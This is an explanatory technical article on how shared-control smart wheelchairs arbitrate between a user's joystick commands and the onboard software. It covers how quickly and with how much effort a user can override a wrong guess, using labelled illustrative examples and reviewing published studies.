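# How quickly smart wheelchairs yield when the user corrects a wrong guess

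## What happens when a shared-control wheelchair guesses wrong

A shared-control wheelchair is a powered wheelchair that combines commands from its user, usually given through a joystick, with commands from an onboard computer. The computer uses sensors to estimate where the user wants to go and what is in the way. These chairs help people who find steering slow, tiring or unsafe. But when the computer's estimate is wrong, the chair steers towards a place the user does not want to go, or stops for no good reason, and the user has to correct it, a problem that ordinary powered chairs do not have. How much time and effort the correction takes depends largely on the rule for combining the two commands, which engineers call arbitration.

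### Who drives powered wheelchairs, and why some drivers need help

*Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives* cites a World Health Organization estimate that about 65 million people worldwide need a wheelchair. In the United States in 2002, about 2.7 million people living outside institutions used wheeled mobility devices, and roughly 30% of them had a powered wheelchair or a scooter. These counts are old, and the number of powered chairs has probably grown as populations have aged.

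There is no typical powered wheelchair user, according to *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*. People of any age may need one because of an injury or disease affecting the nerves, muscles or bones. The standard control is a hand joystick. For people who cannot use one, Leaman and La (2017), in *A Comprehensive Review of Smart Wheelchairs*, list chin joysticks, head joysticks and sip-and-puff tubes, which the user operates by breathing in and out.

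Some people cannot drive a powered wheelchair safely with any existing control. *How many people would benefit from a smart wheelchair?* (Simpson, LoPresti and Cooper, 2008) cites a survey of 65 US clinicians, who reported that between 10 and 40% of their clients who wanted a powered chair could not have one for this reason, because of poor motor function, sensory impairment or cognitive deficits. The paper also lists symptoms that interfere with driving among the diagnoses that lead people to use wheelchairs. Two matter particularly here because they move the hand that holds the joystick. Spasticity, an involuntary tightening of the muscles, affects 70 to 90% of people with cerebral palsy and 65 to 90% of people with multiple sclerosis. Tremor, a rhythmic shaking, affects 63% of people with Parkinson's disease and 10 to 20% of people with cerebral palsy. These percentages cover everyone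 with the diagnosis, whether or not they use a wheelchair, and Simpson and colleagues expect some symptoms to be more common among those who do. Other symptoms limit what the user can see. Weak neck muscles, for example, can make it impossible to look behind the chair.

*A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, by Loke, Goh and colleagues, describes a recent trial with four drivers. A 65-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a progressive loss of motor neurons) did not trust himself to control his chair consistently and worried about damaging things at home. A 29-year-old man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision veered off course, especially when he tried to go straight. Two men with complete spinal cord injuries at the neck drove by sip-and-puff and by switches in the headrest. One had trouble in reverse and around people,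 and the other described mental fatigue and a fear of hurting someone.

Assistance helped one of these men much more than another. With LUCI, a commercial collision-avoidance accessory, switched on, the man with cerebral palsy went from 33 safety incidents to 4, and clinicians' scores of his driving skill rose from 49 to 84 out of 100. The man with ALS scored 91 without it and 92 with it. Four people are too few for a general estimate, but the difference matters when tuning a chair, because a skilled driver has little to gain from the software and still has to put up with its mistakes.

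### How shared control works

A smart wheelchair is usually a standard powered chair with an added computer and sensors. With some smart chairs, the user names a destination and the chair drives there. Simpson and colleagues consider this suitable for people who cannot plan or follow a route and who spend most of their time in one controlled environment. With shared control, the user keeps driving. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) defines shared control as combining the user's input with the robot's autonomous actions to achieve the user's intended goals.

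Meeting that definition is difficult because the computer has to find out what the intended goals are. *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why designers mostly avoid asking the user: wheelchair users choose their path as they go, in response to what is around them, and for some users stating a goal is difficult or impossible. The software instead infers the goal repeatedly from the joystick and the surroundings, in a loop of five steps.

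1. Read the joystick. The position of the stick gives the user command, which says how fast to go and how sharply to turn.
2. Infer a goal or a hazard. Software that looks for goals gives each candidate, such as a door or a desk, a probability; this set of probabilities is its belief. Software that looks for hazards builds a picture of nearby obstacles. Levine, Bell and Koren, in *NavChair*, describe a University of Michigan research chair of the 1990s that collected sonar readings in a grid of probable obstacle positions.
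3. Compute the autonomy command, which is what the software would do if it were driving alone. For a goal, this means planning a path and working out the speed and turn that follow it. For a hazard, it may only mean a lower speed or a safer heading.
4. Arbitrate. The arbitration rule takes the user command and the autonomy command and produces the executed command.
5. Drive the motors. In the CoNav Chair, a recent Michigan prototype that Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoNav Chair*, built on a commercial base, a laptop sends the executed command to a circuit board. The board turns it into two voltages, one for forward speed and one for rotation, and the chair's own electronics pass these on to the wheels.

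Real wheelchairs merge or skip some of these steps. A chair that only prevents collisions never estimates the user's goal, and some planners handle arbitration as part of planning.

LUCI recalculates its limits on the user's command 10 times a second, and REACT, the algorithm that Loke and colleagues added to it, runs 40 times a second. Waiting for the next update therefore delays a correction by at most a tenth of a second. If a chair takes seconds to yield, the delay comes from the inference, the plan or the arbitration, and a faster processor will not necessarily shorten it.

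### Four ways to arbitrate

Linear blending adds the user's and the software's commands in set proportions, such as 60% user and 40% software. The software's share is called the autonomy weight, α, and runs from 0 (user alone) to 1 (software alone). Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues call this kind of linear combination the traditional control law for shared-control wheelchairs.

Confidence-weighted arbitration also mixes the user's and the chair's commands, but the autonomy weight changes as the chair moves. It rises when the evidence clearly favors one goal and falls when it is ambiguous.

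Optimization-based shared control gives each possible movement a penalty and executes the movement with the lowest one. The penalty typically increases the more the movement departs from what the user asked for and the closer it brings the chair to obstacles. The NavChair chose its direction of travel this way, and the CoNav Chair applies the same idea to a sequence of future movements.

A safeguarding filter passes the user's command through unchanged unless it classifies the command as unsafe, in which case it slows, stops or redirects the chair. LUCI slows and stops the chair, and REACT also redirects it.

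### A wrong goal and a false hazard

Suppose a chair rolls towards a wall with a doorway and a desk beside it. The user wants the desk, but the software infers that the user wants the doorway and steers there. The software has chosen the wrong goal, and better sensors would not prevent this, because the sensors have made no mistake. Levine and colleagues observed that the presence of a door does not imply that the user wishes to go through it. Bell, Levine and colleagues (1993) made the same point about a desk in *An Identification Technique for Adaptive Shared Control in Human-Machine Systems*. The user may want to pull up to the desk or drive past it, and the surroundings alone cannot show which.

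The Michigan group's software monitored the driver as well as the room. It applied small disturbances, such as a brief offset in the joystick's resting position, and modelled how the driver responded. In preliminary tests with two people, it could distinguish driving in an open room from driving in a hallway with 80 to 94% accuracy after a single response, and accuracy approached 100% as data accumulated. That is a good result from so little data, but 6 to 20% of first judgements were still wrong. Telling a room from a hallway is also a coarser distinction than telling which of two objects in the same room the person wants to reach.

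The other kind of wrong guess is a false hazard, where the chair slows or stops for an obstacle that is not there. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* summarises an earlier nursing-home trial in which bumps on the floor and gaps in the chair's sensor skirt were among the causes of false or missed collisions. LUCI's makers put their false-positive rate at about 4% in a safety report published by Mobility Management (2021). They define a false positive as a case in which an experienced driver would have to use the override button although there is no valid obstacle. They accept such errors by design, since the system slows or stops the chair in uncertain cases.

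A similar problem occurs when the obstacle is real but the user wants to touch it. People push doors open with the footplate, or jam the chair against a surface so they can transfer out safely, and LUCI will stop them short, according to the same report in Mobility Management. Although the sensors are correct, stopping is the wrong decision, and both the result for the user and the remedy are the same as with a false hazard.

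The two errors call for different corrections. With a wrong goal, the chair keeps moving, so any delay brings it closer to the wrong place. The user responds by pushing the stick in a new direction, which at least gives the software new evidence. With a false hazard, the chair usually stands still or creeps, so the user loses time but seldom ends up somewhere unwanted. The user's natural response is to keep pushing in the same direction, but the software has just blocked that command, and repeating it gives the software no evidence that the obstacle does not exist. Chairs with a safeguarding filter therefore tend to need a separate override button.

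### One joystick for corrections and for spasms

When the chair wrongly turns left, a user who notices pushes the joystick to the right. This is a corrective input, a command meant to change what the chair is doing. A spasm in the same arm can also push the joystick to the right. The computer receives a rightward signal in both cases, and the two signals may be identical at first.

Song and colleagues call this the action-noise dilemma. In their illustration, the software predicts a movement towards one goal while the user's command points to another. If the software filters out the command as noise but the user meant it, the user ends up in the wrong place. If the software obeys a command that was noise, the user gets no help when they need it. On a wheelchair, the second error can also take the form of a false override, in which a movement the user did not intend switches the assistance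 off.

Shared-control software commonly uses a disagreement threshold, handing control back when the user's command differs from the autonomy command by more than a set amount. Song and colleagues object that a command above the threshold may still be unintended, and that the choice of threshold has no theoretical justification. Both objections seem right. A strong spasm, for example, could produce a large command that the user didn't intend. Their system instead weighs the user's command against a learned prediction, according to how uncertain each is, so control changes gradually. Somebody still has to make a choice about each user, because the calculation includes a model of how noisy the user's commands are, and that model has to be fitted to the person in the chair. The fit may not last, since Simpson and colleagues note that the symptoms of multiple sclerosis can change within hours.

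Much of the published testing shows little about whether a chair can tell a deliberate correction from a spasm, though the people who most need the assistance often make both movements. Xu and colleagues tried the CoNav Chair with 21 people who had no impairment. Song and colleagues tested their system with people at keyboards and with monkeys that had neural implants, but not on a wheelchair. Such tests can show whether a chair finds its way and responds to a deliberate correction. Timing offers some help in separating deliberate from involuntary movements, since a tremor reverses direction several times a second and a deliberate push usually does not.

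### The running example

The four schemes can be compared using one numerical example. A chair moves at 0.5 m/s and is 2 m from a fork, with a doorway on the left and a desk on the right. Turn commands and joystick inputs both run from -1 (full left) to +1 (full right). The user wants the desk, but the software has guessed the doorway, so the autonomy command is -0.5. The correction succeeds when the executed turn command reaches +0.2.

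Without assistance, the chair executes the user's command unchanged, so a deflection of 0.2 to the right is enough. Any push beyond 0.2 is extra effort that the assistance causes when it is wrong. At this speed the chair reaches the fork in 4 seconds, and the user needs part of that time to notice the error.

These figures are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from a particular chair. The speed is fairly slow. In the NavChair's hallway tests, a blindfolded driver with obstacle avoidance averaged a little under 0.8 m/s, and an experienced driver without it reached 1.62 m/s. *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception* recommends about 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) for autonomous wheelchairs indoors, based on a study of 20 able-bodied people in their twenties. At that speed, the 4 seconds would shrink to 1.4 seconds.

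The user can always stop the chair instead of correcting it, but speed affects stopping even more than it affects correcting. The same study recommends braking at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s². At the gentler rate, a chair moving at 0.5 m/s stops in about 0.3 m, so the user can try to correct it for almost 3.4 seconds and still stop before the fork. At 5 km/h, the chair would need 2.4 m to stop, which is more than the distance remaining.

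## How to measure the time and effort a correction takes

When a chair takes two seconds to turn away from the wrong doorway, the arbitration rule may be slow, or the driver may have spent most of that time noticing the error. A better rule helps only in the first case, so anyone who tunes or compares arbitration rules needs to measure the parts of the delay separately.

### The parts of the delay

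A correction starts when the user notices that the chair is heading for the wrong place. The user then moves the joystick, the arbitration yields, and the chair responds. Only the time the arbitration takes to yield is due to the arbitration scheme. The speed of the user's hand depends on the user and the type of control, and the chair's response depends on its weight, motors and acceleration settings.

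An ordinary log records when the joystick moved, when the executed command changed and, if the chair has wheel encoders, when the chair turned, but not when the user noticed the error. Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, combined eye tracking with a secondary task to assess wheelchair drivers' attention and workload. Eye tracking can show where drivers are looking, but they may look at a doorway for some time before realising that the chair is going there.

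How soon people correct a robot also depends on how it moves. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied people who took hold of a robot's gripper to redirect it. They tried to predict when people would correct it from seven features of the motion, including how directly the gripper was heading for the goal. They also cite their earlier work, in which people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. Wheelchair users may take longer to notice an error if the chair steers gently towards the wrong doorway than if it turns sharply. An arbitration scheme can therefore lengthen the noticing time without being slower to yield, so it is worth reporting the total delay as well as its parts.

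### Computing override time and effort from a log

Override time runs from the start of the corrective input until the executed command is in the direction the user wants. Both moments need an exact definition. In the running example, a turn command of +0.2 takes the chair to the desk. Timing can start when the user command first reaches +0.2, because an unassisted chair would respond correctly from that moment.

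It is harder to decide when to stop timing a correction than when to start. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *I've Changed My Mind*, which studied a kitchen robot whose human partner switches recipes halfway through. They counted the steps until the robot first guessed the new recipe, but found this measure noisy because a robot can guess right by chance. They therefore also recorded when the robot made its last incorrect guess, after which it had settled on the new recipe. An executed wheelchair command can likewise reach +0.2 briefly and then drop below it.

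A workable rule is to stop the clock when the executed command reaches +0.2, provided it stays at or above that level for the next half second, ignoring any drop while the user is asking for less than +0.2. Without that exception, letting go of the stick would count as the chair failing to yield. Under this rule, a chair without assistance has an override time of zero.

Three quantities describe override effort over the same period:

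- **Peak deflection** is the furthest the user pushed the stick.
- **Integrated deflection** is the deflection added up over time. A value of 1 equals one second at full deflection.
- **The number of separate inputs** counts how often the user pushed the stick, returned it to neutral and pushed again.

The log below is invented and has a sample every 0.2 seconds. The autonomy command stays at -0.5 while the autonomy weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

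| Time (s) | User command | Executed command | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.0 | -0.30 | A prompt at 0.0 s sends the user to the desk |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | -0.14 | First push begins |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | -0.06 | |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | -0.30 | User lets go |
| 1.2 | +0.8 | +0.15 | Second push begins |
| 1.4 | +1.0 | +0.25 | Executed command passes +0.2 |
| 1.6 | +0.6 | +0.05 | User eases off and the command falls back |
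| 1.8 | +0.9 | +0.34 | Executed command passes +0.2 and stays there |
| 2.0 | +0.9 | +0.34 | |
| 2.2 | +0.9 | +0.48 | |
| 2.4 | +0.8 | +0.41 | |

The corrective input starts at 0.6 seconds and the arbitration yields at 1.8 seconds, so the override time is 1.2 seconds. Stopping the clock at the first crossing would have given 0.8 seconds, but at 1.6 seconds the user was still pushing well to the right and getting almost no turn. The peak deflection is 1.0. The six samples from 0.6 to 1.6 seconds sum to 3.4, which multiplied by 0.2 seconds gives an integrated deflection of 0.68. There are two separate inputs, because easing off at 1.6 seconds did not return the stick to neutral.

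Suppose the wheel encoders show that the chair starts turning right at 2.1 seconds. The delay is made up of 0.6 seconds for the user to react, 1.2 for the arbitration and 0.3 for the chair to respond. At 0.5 m/s, the chair has by then travelled 1.05 m of the 2 m to the fork. Halving the arbitration time would save 30 cm.

A real log needs a higher sampling rate, since sampling every 0.2 seconds can shift the result by 0.2 seconds. At 20 samples a second, the error shrinks to 0.05 seconds. The same calculation works for a false hazard if forward speed replaces the turn command and presses of an override button count as inputs. For a user who drives by sip-and-puff or simple switches, every input has the same strength, so peak deflection is of little use, and the duration and number of inputs are better measures.

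### A test that makes the chair wrong on purpose

The software's natural wrong guesses come at unpredictable moments and differ from one drive to the next. A tester can produce comparable wrong guesses by letting the software settle on one goal and then sending the user to another.

1. **Switch the goal at a fixed place.** *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a test in which 12 people steered a robot arm towards objects on a desk. When the arm crossed a line that the participants could not see, a sound told them to go for a different object. On a wheelchair, the line can be a position on the floor map. Each participant then gets the instruction at the same distance from the fork, and the log records the exact time.

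2. **Vary how late the switch comes.** A late switch leaves less room, and the software has had longer to become sure of the old goal. In their target-switch experiment with a virtual robot, Song and colleagues moved the target at a random point 40 to 60% of the way there. For the running example, switches at 2 m, 1.5 m and 1 m from the fork leave 4, 3 and 2 seconds. With room left for gentle braking, the last case gives the user only about 1.4 seconds.

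3. **Mix in trials without a switch.** Otherwise participants learn to expect one and keep a hand ready. Song and colleagues included such trials and left them out of the analysis. For a wheelchair they are worth analysing, because any loss of assistance in a trial where the user never changed goals is a false override.

4. **Replay recorded tremor.** Record the joystick while the intended driver tries to hold it steady, then add that recording in software to a scripted user command. Each scheme receives exactly the same shaking. Replaying it without a goal switch shows how often tremor alone switches the assistance off. With a switch, it shows whether tremor delays a real correction.

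5. **Fix in advance what counts as success.** This includes the required turn command, how long it must last and a time limit. In the running example, a sensible limit is the last moment at which the chair can still stop before the fork.

Studies should report the share of trials in which the chair never yields next to the median override time, because an average over the successful trials leaves these failures out. Suppose one chair yields after 0.5 seconds in eight trials out of ten and never in the other two, while another always takes 0.8 seconds. That average favours the first chair, though most users would probably prefer the second.

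The order of the conditions matters too. Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, had 20 students drive a simulated wheelchair with two kinds of assistance, half starting with each. Some who had failed to get through a doorway with the first system intervened early with the second because they expected it to fail as well. If everyone had driven the systems in the same order, these early interventions would have skewed the results for only one of them.

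A goal-switch test differs from everyday errors in two ways. First, the prompt tells users that the goal has changed, so they do not have to notice that the chair is wrong. This suits a test of arbitration but makes the total delay shorter than in ordinary use. Second, the user was steering towards the old goal until the switch, so the software has good evidence for that goal, perhaps better than when it misreads an ambiguous approach. Schemes that accumulate evidence may therefore perform worse in the test than in daily driving. To include the time users take to notice the error, the tester can instead give the software a wrong goal from the start without warning the user.

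Scripted joystick commands can replace the human driver in early tests. Sudden pushes to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 of full deflection show which ones the chair obeys and how long it takes to respond to each. But when the chair resists, a person may push harder, let go or give up, which a scripted push does not reproduce. Later tests therefore need people, preferably those who will use the chair.

### What the existing measures miss

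#### Disagreement between commands

Loke and colleagues compared the user's input with the command that the assistance passed on to the chair, measuring the difference in heading as an angle and the difference in magnitude as a percentage. Even without assistance, the two differed on average by 6.0 degrees in heading (standard deviation 4.1 degrees) and 11.2% in magnitude (standard deviation 6.3 percentage points). They attributed this baseline to the hardware and software. Testers should measure this baseline on their own chair first, because a disagreement of 5 degrees may not come from the assistance.

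Averaging over a whole drive can hide a slow correction. If the two commands differ by 60 degrees for 1.2 seconds, the average over a one-minute drive rises by only about 1 degree, well within the scatter of the baseline. Researchers should therefore compute disagreement from the moment the corrective input starts.

High disagreement also does not prove that the wheelchair guessed wrong. In the trial by Loke and colleagues, two of the drivers made fewer separate inputs with assistance than without it in most kinds of task, even though disagreement was higher. The assistance changed their commands, but apparently in ways that saved them work.

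*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* instead compares the user's command with the robot's own. It measures disagreement as one minus the average cosine similarity, which is 0 when the two commands always point the same way and 2 when they are always opposed. When participants kept alternating between goals, ordinary blending produced more disagreement than driving without assistance. The measure is useful for judging the software's guesses, but it does not show when the wheelchair starts to follow the user's correction. The robot's command may still point towards the doorway after the executed command has turned towards the desk.

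#### The angle as a measure of agency

Users may also care about how much control they feel they have, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, proposed estimating one part of it from the angle between the user command **u** and the executed command **e**:

θ = atan2(|**e** × **u**|, **e** · **u**)

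The cross product grows as the two directions diverge, and the dot product is positive when they roughly agree. The angle is 0 degrees when the robot moves in the requested direction and 180 degrees when it moves the opposite way.

In the experiment, 24 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can, in pairs of trials. The autonomy weight in the second trial of each pair was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. After each pair, participants rated statements about the second trial, such as whether they had felt in control of the arm. The ratings fell as the weight rose, and the larger average angles occurred in trials rated below the neutral point. Participants noticed a difference in autonomy weight of 0.2 more often than not, but usually missed a difference of 0.1.

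The arm always had the correct goal in this experiment, so the lower ratings do not reflect wrong guesses. People felt less in control even when the robot was taking them where they wanted to go, usually by a shorter path. Collier and colleagues expect the angle to measure only the immediate feeling of control, not a person's considered judgement of who was in charge. They also warn against applying their results directly to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently.

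The angle also ignores speed, which is a problem for wheelchairs. A chair that slows almost to a stop but keeps moving in the requested direction has an angle of zero. If it stops completely, the executed command has no direction and the angle is undefined. A safeguarding filter could do well on this measure while frustrating the user, so evaluating one also requires the difference in magnitude between the requested and executed commands.

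#### Joystick bouts

A joystick bout starts when the user moves the joystick past a threshold and ends when it returns to neutral. Loke and colleagues counted and timed these bouts. They treated fewer, longer bouts as an improvement, since many short ones may mean the driver keeps having to correct the course.

This makes sense for a whole drive but can be misleading for a single correction. A user who has to lean on the stick for three seconds before the chair yields produces one long bout, while a user whose chair yields at once may produce a short one. The first looks better by the usual reading, although the correction took far more effort. The number of bouts therefore has to be reported with the override time and the integrated deflection.

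#### Share of time under user control

Xu and colleagues compared the CoNav Chair's modes using the control percentage, a measure based on how often the user gives joystick input. Their 21 participants drove along a corridor obstructed by eight whiteboards and two inflatable figures, covering a straight-line distance of about 25 m. They drove it twice each under manual control, full autonomy and shared control. The control percentage was 61.2% in manual mode and 14.0% in shared mode, and average completion time fell from 92.1 to 72.5 seconds.

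The saving in joystick work is large, but it mostly shows that the chair drove itself. Participants chose a destination on a screen before setting off, then used the joystick when they wanted to change speed or direction. Because the software was given the goal, the test did not show what happens when it guesses wrong. The percentage also does not separate corrections from ordinary steering. Joystick work could even fall because users found that pushing the stick had little effect and stopped trying.

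Two features of the study may also have made shared control look better than it was. Everyone drove in manual mode first and in shared mode last, so they had practised the course before using shared mode. The completion times also leave out nine runs that ended early after a collision, five of them in shared mode. Over all the runs, there were 18 collisions in shared mode, 27 in manual mode and 158 under full autonomy, but the difference between shared and manual was not statistically significant.

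### When the driver can see the robot's guess

Users could notice a wrong guess before the chair turned the wrong way if they could see which goal the software had inferred. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues tested this idea with a robot arm in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026). Their 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, used a game controller to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling in a more cluttered scene.

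Each participant tried six conditions in random order within each task. Two had no feedback: direct control without assistance, and shared control. The other four added feedback to the same shared control. In two of these, a tablet outlined either the robot's top guess or all the candidates with their confidence scores. In the other two, a voice in the participant's headphones either named the new object whenever the guess changed or read out the likely candidates with their scores. The inference and blending were the same in all five shared-control conditions, so differences between those conditions came from what the participants saw or heard.

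Feedback increased the share of time in which the robot's inferred goal matched the real one. The effect was statistically significant for shelving (F(4, 96) = 8.15) and sorting (F(4, 96) = 20.89). F compares the differences between conditions with the random variation, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a real difference. Corrective inputs also fell (F(4, 96) = 18.56 for shelving and 9.49 for sorting). All four kinds of feedback did better than shared control without feedback on both measures, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

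More information did not reliably help. Just over half of the participants preferred the display with all the confidence scores for the shelving task, but only 16% preferred it for the cluttered sorting task, where 48% preferred the single outline. The single outline was also the only feedback that significantly raised trust, and it did so only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

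For a wheelchair, this suggests showing or naming one inferred goal and leaving out the probabilities. But the experiment used a robot arm on a table, so participants could safely look at a tablet, whereas a wheelchair driver has to watch the route. A brief spoken cue might therefore suit a wheelchair better than it suited the arm, even though participants generally preferred the visual displays. This would need to be tested with wheelchair users.

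The result for corrective inputs also depends on an unusual definition. Belsare and colleagues counted how often the robot's inferred goal changed during a trial, rather than how often the user moved the joystick, on the grounds that only the user's input could change the goal. This is reasonable when every condition uses the same inference. It would be a poor way to compare arbitration schemes, because software that kept a wrong goal through three hard pushes of the joystick would record no changes and so get the best possible score.

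### Override time in published wheelchair studies

No wheelchair study appears to directly report override time, the time from the start of a correction until the chair yields. Loke and colleagues instead report disagreement and bouts, and Xu and colleagues report the control percentage.

The simulated wheelchair study by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to measuring the time and effort a correction takes. They measured responsiveness as the distance between the path participants drove and the path they had been asked to follow. They also report an "intervention time", which is actually the percentage of steering commands that were not zero. It doesn't record when a correction starts or succeeds, so a driver who makes ten quick corrections can get the same figure as one who struggles through a single slow one.

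Work on other robots has a similar gap. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) separates total task time from the time the user spent teleoperating the robot. Its 12 participants said that one of the compared methods "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting with the wrong goal. Teleoperation time includes these struggles, but it also includes steering that went well, so it doesn't isolate the time spent on corrections.

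Researchers could probably obtain the missing figures without new hardware. Jiang and colleagues recorded the user's commands and the wheelchair's path, sampling the steering 20 times a second, and Loke and colleagues compared user input with the executed command throughout their trials. Such recordings usually lack a mark showing when the user wanted something different from what the chair was doing. A goal-switch prompt supplies that mark, and the rest of the calculation needs only the user's command and the executed command.

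## Linear blending: how far the user must push

Linear blending is the easiest of the four schemes to analyse, because the executed command is a weighted average of the other two:

executed command = (1 − α) × user command + α × autonomy command

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) cites eight wheelchair papers that use linear blending. The two weights add up to 1, so the designer chooses only one. It may be constant or vary with the situation, for example with the distance to the nearest obstacle. Weights that depend on the software's estimate of the goal add a delay, because the estimate has to change before the weights can.

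### The break-even deflection

In the running example, the autonomy command is -0.5 and the user needs an executed command of +0.2. Putting both into the formula and solving for the user command gives the break-even deflection, the smallest push that takes the chair to the desk:

break-even deflection = (0.2 + 0.5α) / (1 − α)

| α | Break-even deflection | Executed command at full deflection | Executed command at 0.6 deflection |
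|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +1.00 | +0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | +0.70 | +0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | +0.55 | +0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | +0.10 | -0.06 |
| 0.8 | 3.00 | -0.20 | -0.28 |

The break-even deflection rises steeply with α because a larger α weakens the user's push and strengthens the command it has to overcome. Once α exceeds about 0.53, the user would have to push the joystick further than it goes. For someone who can deflect the stick only to 0.6, the limit on α is about 0.36. A setting of 0.4 would therefore make correction impossible for that person, and would feel heavy even to a driver who can use the joystick's full range.

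Below the limit, the chair yields as soon as the stick passes the break-even point. Suppose the user takes half a second to move the stick from the centre to full deflection. An unassisted chair would respond at 0.2. Moving the stick from there to the break-even point takes 0.15 seconds at α = 0.3, where that point is 0.5, and 0.35 seconds at α = 0.5, where it is 0.9. These override times are short, so linear blending mostly makes the user push harder, until α passes the limit and the override time becomes infinite.

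The user also has to keep pushing. If they let go of the stick at α = 0.5, the executed command is -0.25 and the chair turns back towards the doorway. The push required can also grow, because a planner that is still steering for the doorway will usually command a sharper left turn as the chair moves right. If the autonomy command grows from -0.5 to -1, the break-even deflection rises from 0.5 to 0.71 at α = 0.3, and from 0.9 to 1.4 at α = 0.5, which is more than the stick can reach.

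Blending the forward speed in the same way makes it harder to stop. With α = 0.5 and an autonomy command of 0.5 m/s, a user who releases the joystick still moves at 0.25 m/s, and has to command 0.5 m/s in reverse to stand still. The simulated wheelchair of Jiang and colleagues also kept driving when the user released the joystick, but pulling the joystick backwards was a separate brake command. A real chair with blended speed needs a similar stop command that bypasses the blending.

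### Tremor and corrections shrink together

Linear blending smooths a shaky driver's course. At α = 0.5, a tremor that moves the stick by 0.2 either way changes the executed command by 0.1. This is useful when the software has guessed the right goal. But blending also halves a deliberate correction, so the correction is no easier to distinguish from the tremor than before.

Linear blending responds to a spasm as it does to a deliberate push of the same size, so no value of α blocks a spasm without also blocking the push. If the user's arm jerks the stick fully to the right at α = 0.5, the executed command is +0.25 and the chair turns towards the desk. At α = 0.6 the command is +0.10, which is too little to reach the desk, but a deliberate full push now fails as well. With a fixed weight, though, a spasm cannot switch the assistance off, and the autonomy command has the same share after the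 spasm as before.

Tremor also increases the push needed for a correction. To keep the executed command at +0.2 or above through every swing, a user with a tremor of 0.2 has to push 0.2 beyond the break-even point on average. This raises the average push to 0.7 at α = 0.3 and lowers the limit on α from 0.53 to about 0.46. These figures slightly overstate the effect, because a heavy chair hardly responds to a dip lasting a tenth of a second.

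### Ceilings on the autonomy weight

A designer can keep corrections possible by capping α. The right cap depends on r, the furthest the user can reliably push the stick, and s, the strongest turn the software may command in the wrong direction:

highest usable α = (r − 0.2) / (r + s)

With s = 0.5, this gives the limits of 0.53 and 0.36 on the software's share found above. If the software may command a full turn, the limits drop to 0.40 for a user with full reach and 0.25 for one who reaches 0.6. Restricting the software to turns of 0.3 raises them to 0.62 and 0.44. This restriction may suit a weak user better, since the software can then have a larger share while commanding gentler turns.

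Reach can differ between left and right. Fdez-Carmona, Urdiales and Sandoval, in *Reactive adapted assistance for wheelchair navigation based on a standard skill profile*, note that paralysis of the left side of the body affects turns to the right, and paralysis of the right side affects turns to the left. The weaker direction should therefore set the cap.

A low cap can provide too little help. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, too little autonomy leaves the user with a high workload, while too much erodes the sense of control.

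Some published caps are much higher than these limits. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) capped α at 0.8 on a robot arm so that the user would always have some control. With that cap in the running example, moving the stick from full left to full right changes the executed command only from -0.6 to -0.2, so the chair turns left whatever the user does. A full push to the right could reach +0.2 only if the software had already stopped steering left.

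In one of their tasks, 18 participants had to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others, but the software in one condition accounted only for the two in front. It kept steering towards those, and one participant complained that "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" On seven-point scales, average frustration was 5.28, compared with 1.61 for driving the arm without assistance, and average trust was 2.06, compared with 4.33. The task also took significantly more time and joystick input than with a version that accounted for all three objects. Nobody preferred the two-object version.

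Even so, only one participant failed the task in that condition, which Belsare and colleagues attribute to the cap. Wrong guesses were probably easier to recover from with the arm than they would be with a wheelchair. The arm's α varied with the software's confidence rather than staying at 0.8. The arm also moved at 5 cm/s and had no fork to miss, so people could keep trying to correct it, whereas the driver in the running example has 4 seconds.

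### Weights that depend on the situation

Many wheelchairs raise α near obstacles. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues used the rule α = exp(−C × clearance) in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, where clearance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much room the planner's chosen movement leaves. They tuned the constant C to give the planner a very high degree of control near obstacles. If C were 3, for example, α would pass 0.53 when clearance fell below 0.21, and a user with a reach of 0.6 would become unable to correct the chair at a clearance of 0.34. Users would have the least control in tight places, where a wrong turn is hardest to undo.

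Ten able-bodied people drove a simulated wheelchair through a course with narrow corridors and a doorway. Blending reduced the average number of collisions from 29.0 to 9.4 with a sip-and-puff switch, and from 8.6 to 1.3 with switches in the headrest. It made no significant difference with a joystick, which these drivers could already handle well.

A high α interfered less with the user's choice here than the formula suggests, because the planner had no destination of its own. It aimed for a point 1 m away in whatever direction the user indicated, so pushing right also moved the autonomy command to the right. This is a good way to avoid wrong goals altogether, but such a planner can't help someone who has trouble holding a course.

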